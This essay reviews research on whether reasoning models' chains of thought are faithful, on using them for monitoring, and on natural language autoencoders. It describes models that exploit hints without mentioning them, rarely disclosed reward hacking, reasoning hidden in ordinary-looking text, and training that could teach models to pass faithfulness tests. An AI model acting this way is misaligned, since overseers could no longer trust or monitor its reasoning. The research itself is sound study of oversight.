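James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than ordinary models. The rates in the Anthropic study, though low, may therefore still be an improvement over earlier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently, as the range in Young's results suggests.

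### Unfaithful or incomplete?

The title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025), recalls Jain and Wallace's. One of its authors, Yoshua Bengio, had also co-written the 2014 translation paper that brought attention into NLP. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by disputing the criterion, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. Barez and colleagues value chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they warn against relying on them without further checks and call for causal methods to verify them.

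Zaman and Srivastava agree that checks are needed, but they object to treating an omitted hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A network's computation runs in many parts at once, so a short text has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking an option. The hint test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those chains.

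One test replaced a model's chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the chain of thought had influenced the answer in those cases.

Another was a test that Tutek and colleagues had introduced in 2025. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the model unlearns one reasoning step, while a constraint limits other changes to its behaviour. The model then answers the question without writing a chain. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and a chain passes if it has at least one faithful step. The test applies only when the model originally gives the same answer with and without a chain. For the smallest Llama model, at least 50% of qualifying chains passed, while the Gemma model did worse.

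This test examines the model more directly than editing the text does, because it checks whether the knowledge in a step helps produce the answer inside the network. But it is lenient, since a chain needs only one such step to pass, and longer chains have more chances to pass. A chain can also pass because of a genuine fact it contains, even if it omits the professor's opinion that decided the answer.

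Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for the same question. If $n$ of them lead to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. For the professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains in the Gemma model, and stayed below 0.5 in the two Llama models. For metadata and black squares, extra chains made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since more attempts bring out the missing hint.

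The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Someone who read only one chain would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

In response to a similar worry, Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for all three hints should rise alike. But if each chain has only a 0.1% chance of mentioning a hint, as might be the case for metadata, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is still only about 1.6%, and the curve looks flat.

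The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains that contained none of the hint's words, their findings held. That check doesn't cover the repeated sampling, where the judge could falsely report a mention in every extra chain.

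Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$. Adding the hint turns these into $x_h$ and $c_h$. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c),$$

again averaged over the questions. Suppose the probability is 0.10 without any hint. If adding the professor's opinion but keeping the old chain gives 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the opinion but keeping the new chain gives 0.55, the indirect effect is 0.45, and the chain carries more of the influence than the hint does directly.

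For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero in every combination of small model and task, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect for black squares. Chains of thought therefore often help determine the answer rather than just justify one already settled.

This doesn't make them faithful, because a chain written to justify the hinted answer would raise that answer's probability even in a prompt without the hint. This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's film review, where "Iran" determines the label but the reader sees only "disappointed". Here the professor's opinion determines which argument the model writes, and the argument then produces the answer.

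Zaman and Srivastava are right that a single omission doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false, and that mentioning a hint doesn't prove the model used it. But the hint test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so calling an explanation that omits the hint "incomplete" understates the problem. If the word "black" changed a bail recommendation, an explanation that accurately listed five lesser factors but omitted that word would fail the people who most needed it.

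### How far the comparison with 2019 holds

In both exchanges, a paper's provocative title denied that something widely read as an explanation is one, and a reply argued that the critics' test was too strict. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention offers "an" explanation, not the only one, corresponds to the claim that a chain may omit some causes and remain faithful. Both replies also reached mixed conclusions. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention is often easy to manipulate, and Zaman and Srivastava state that they don't claim all chains are faithful.

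An attention weight is a number in the model's computation, so it is true that the model gave the vector at "waste" a weight of 0.6, even if that weight explains little. A written explanation, such as the sentence about goalkeepers and defenders, need not correspond to anything in the network, and the model could just as easily have written a different one.

In the 2019 debate over attention, nobody knew which words the classifiers had used, so the two sides compared attention with gradients, word removal and other attention weights. When an experimenter adds a hint and the model's answer changes, the experimenter knows at least one cause of the change. The hint test is therefore closer to the planted shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues than to Jain and Wallace's experiments, and an explanation that omits the hint is harder to defend as faithful.

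Developers can also train a model to write explanations that pass a test. Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning artificial hints might teach them only to mention such hints. A model could then pass the hint test and still leave out the real influences on its decisions. Researchers did not train the attention weights studied in 2019 to satisfy an evaluation, except in the adversarial experiments.

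### Usefulness for monitoring

Some developers read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. For this purpose, the text only has to reveal misbehaviour often enough for someone to notice, even if it doesn't describe the computation accurately. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post on this theme, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

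Reading many chains of thought can expose a behaviour even if each chain is unlikely to disclose it. Suppose a model exploits a forbidden hint on 20 questions and each chain has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it. Someone who reads all 20 has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one mention, but a user who reads one explanation has a 75% chance of missing the hint. Repeated sampling is more useful for detecting problems than as evidence of faithfulness, because a developer who suspects a problem can sample 16 chains and needs only one to reveal it. At a disclosure rate of 2%, as in the reward-hacking results, reading 20 chains would expose the behaviour only about a third of the time.

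The usefulness of a chain of thought also depends on which influences it reports. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its chains of thought were a poor full account of what influenced the answers, but quite good for a monitor looking only for harmful influences.

Young describes work by Meek and colleagues showing that models can appear faithful yet remain hard to monitor, because their chains of thought omit key factors. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can also encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. A monitor can't rely on a chain of thought if the model can do harmful reasoning without putting it into readable words.

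### Sentences about a model's activations

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English to try to capture what the model doesn't write down. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the autoencoders' training doesn't ensure that the English accurately describes what the activations do.

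The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for bringing $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The usual score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

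Šekrst and Geld imagine a two-part description of an activation. The first part states that the activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. Readers are interested in the second part, but replacing it with a false account would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. The score can therefore show that a description identifies the activation without showing that it explains what the activation does.

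The rationale models had the same weakness, since a comma could stand for a negative review. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable by starting from summaries written by Claude and penalizing departures from that style. This makes the descriptions plausible but no more accurate.

One of their own experiments supports the criticism. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. A test of truth should not score a false claim higher for being close to the subject. The trends were noisy, but the rate of invented details also did not fall during training.

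Besides using the reconstruction score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on the model to test the descriptions. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This result supports the description far better than a good reconstruction does.

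Šekrst and Geld accept such checks but doubt that they are available where people most want them. Descriptions of some Claude activations indicate that the model believes it is being tested, even when its text doesn't mention this. Making the prompts more realistic changes these descriptions as expected, so some internal state does distinguish tests from ordinary use. That state might represent a belief about being tested or only the fact that the prompt looks artificial, and a more realistic prompt would change it in either case.

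They propose printing the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part that explains its role, and labeling the second part a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't estimate how many of the descriptions are wrong.
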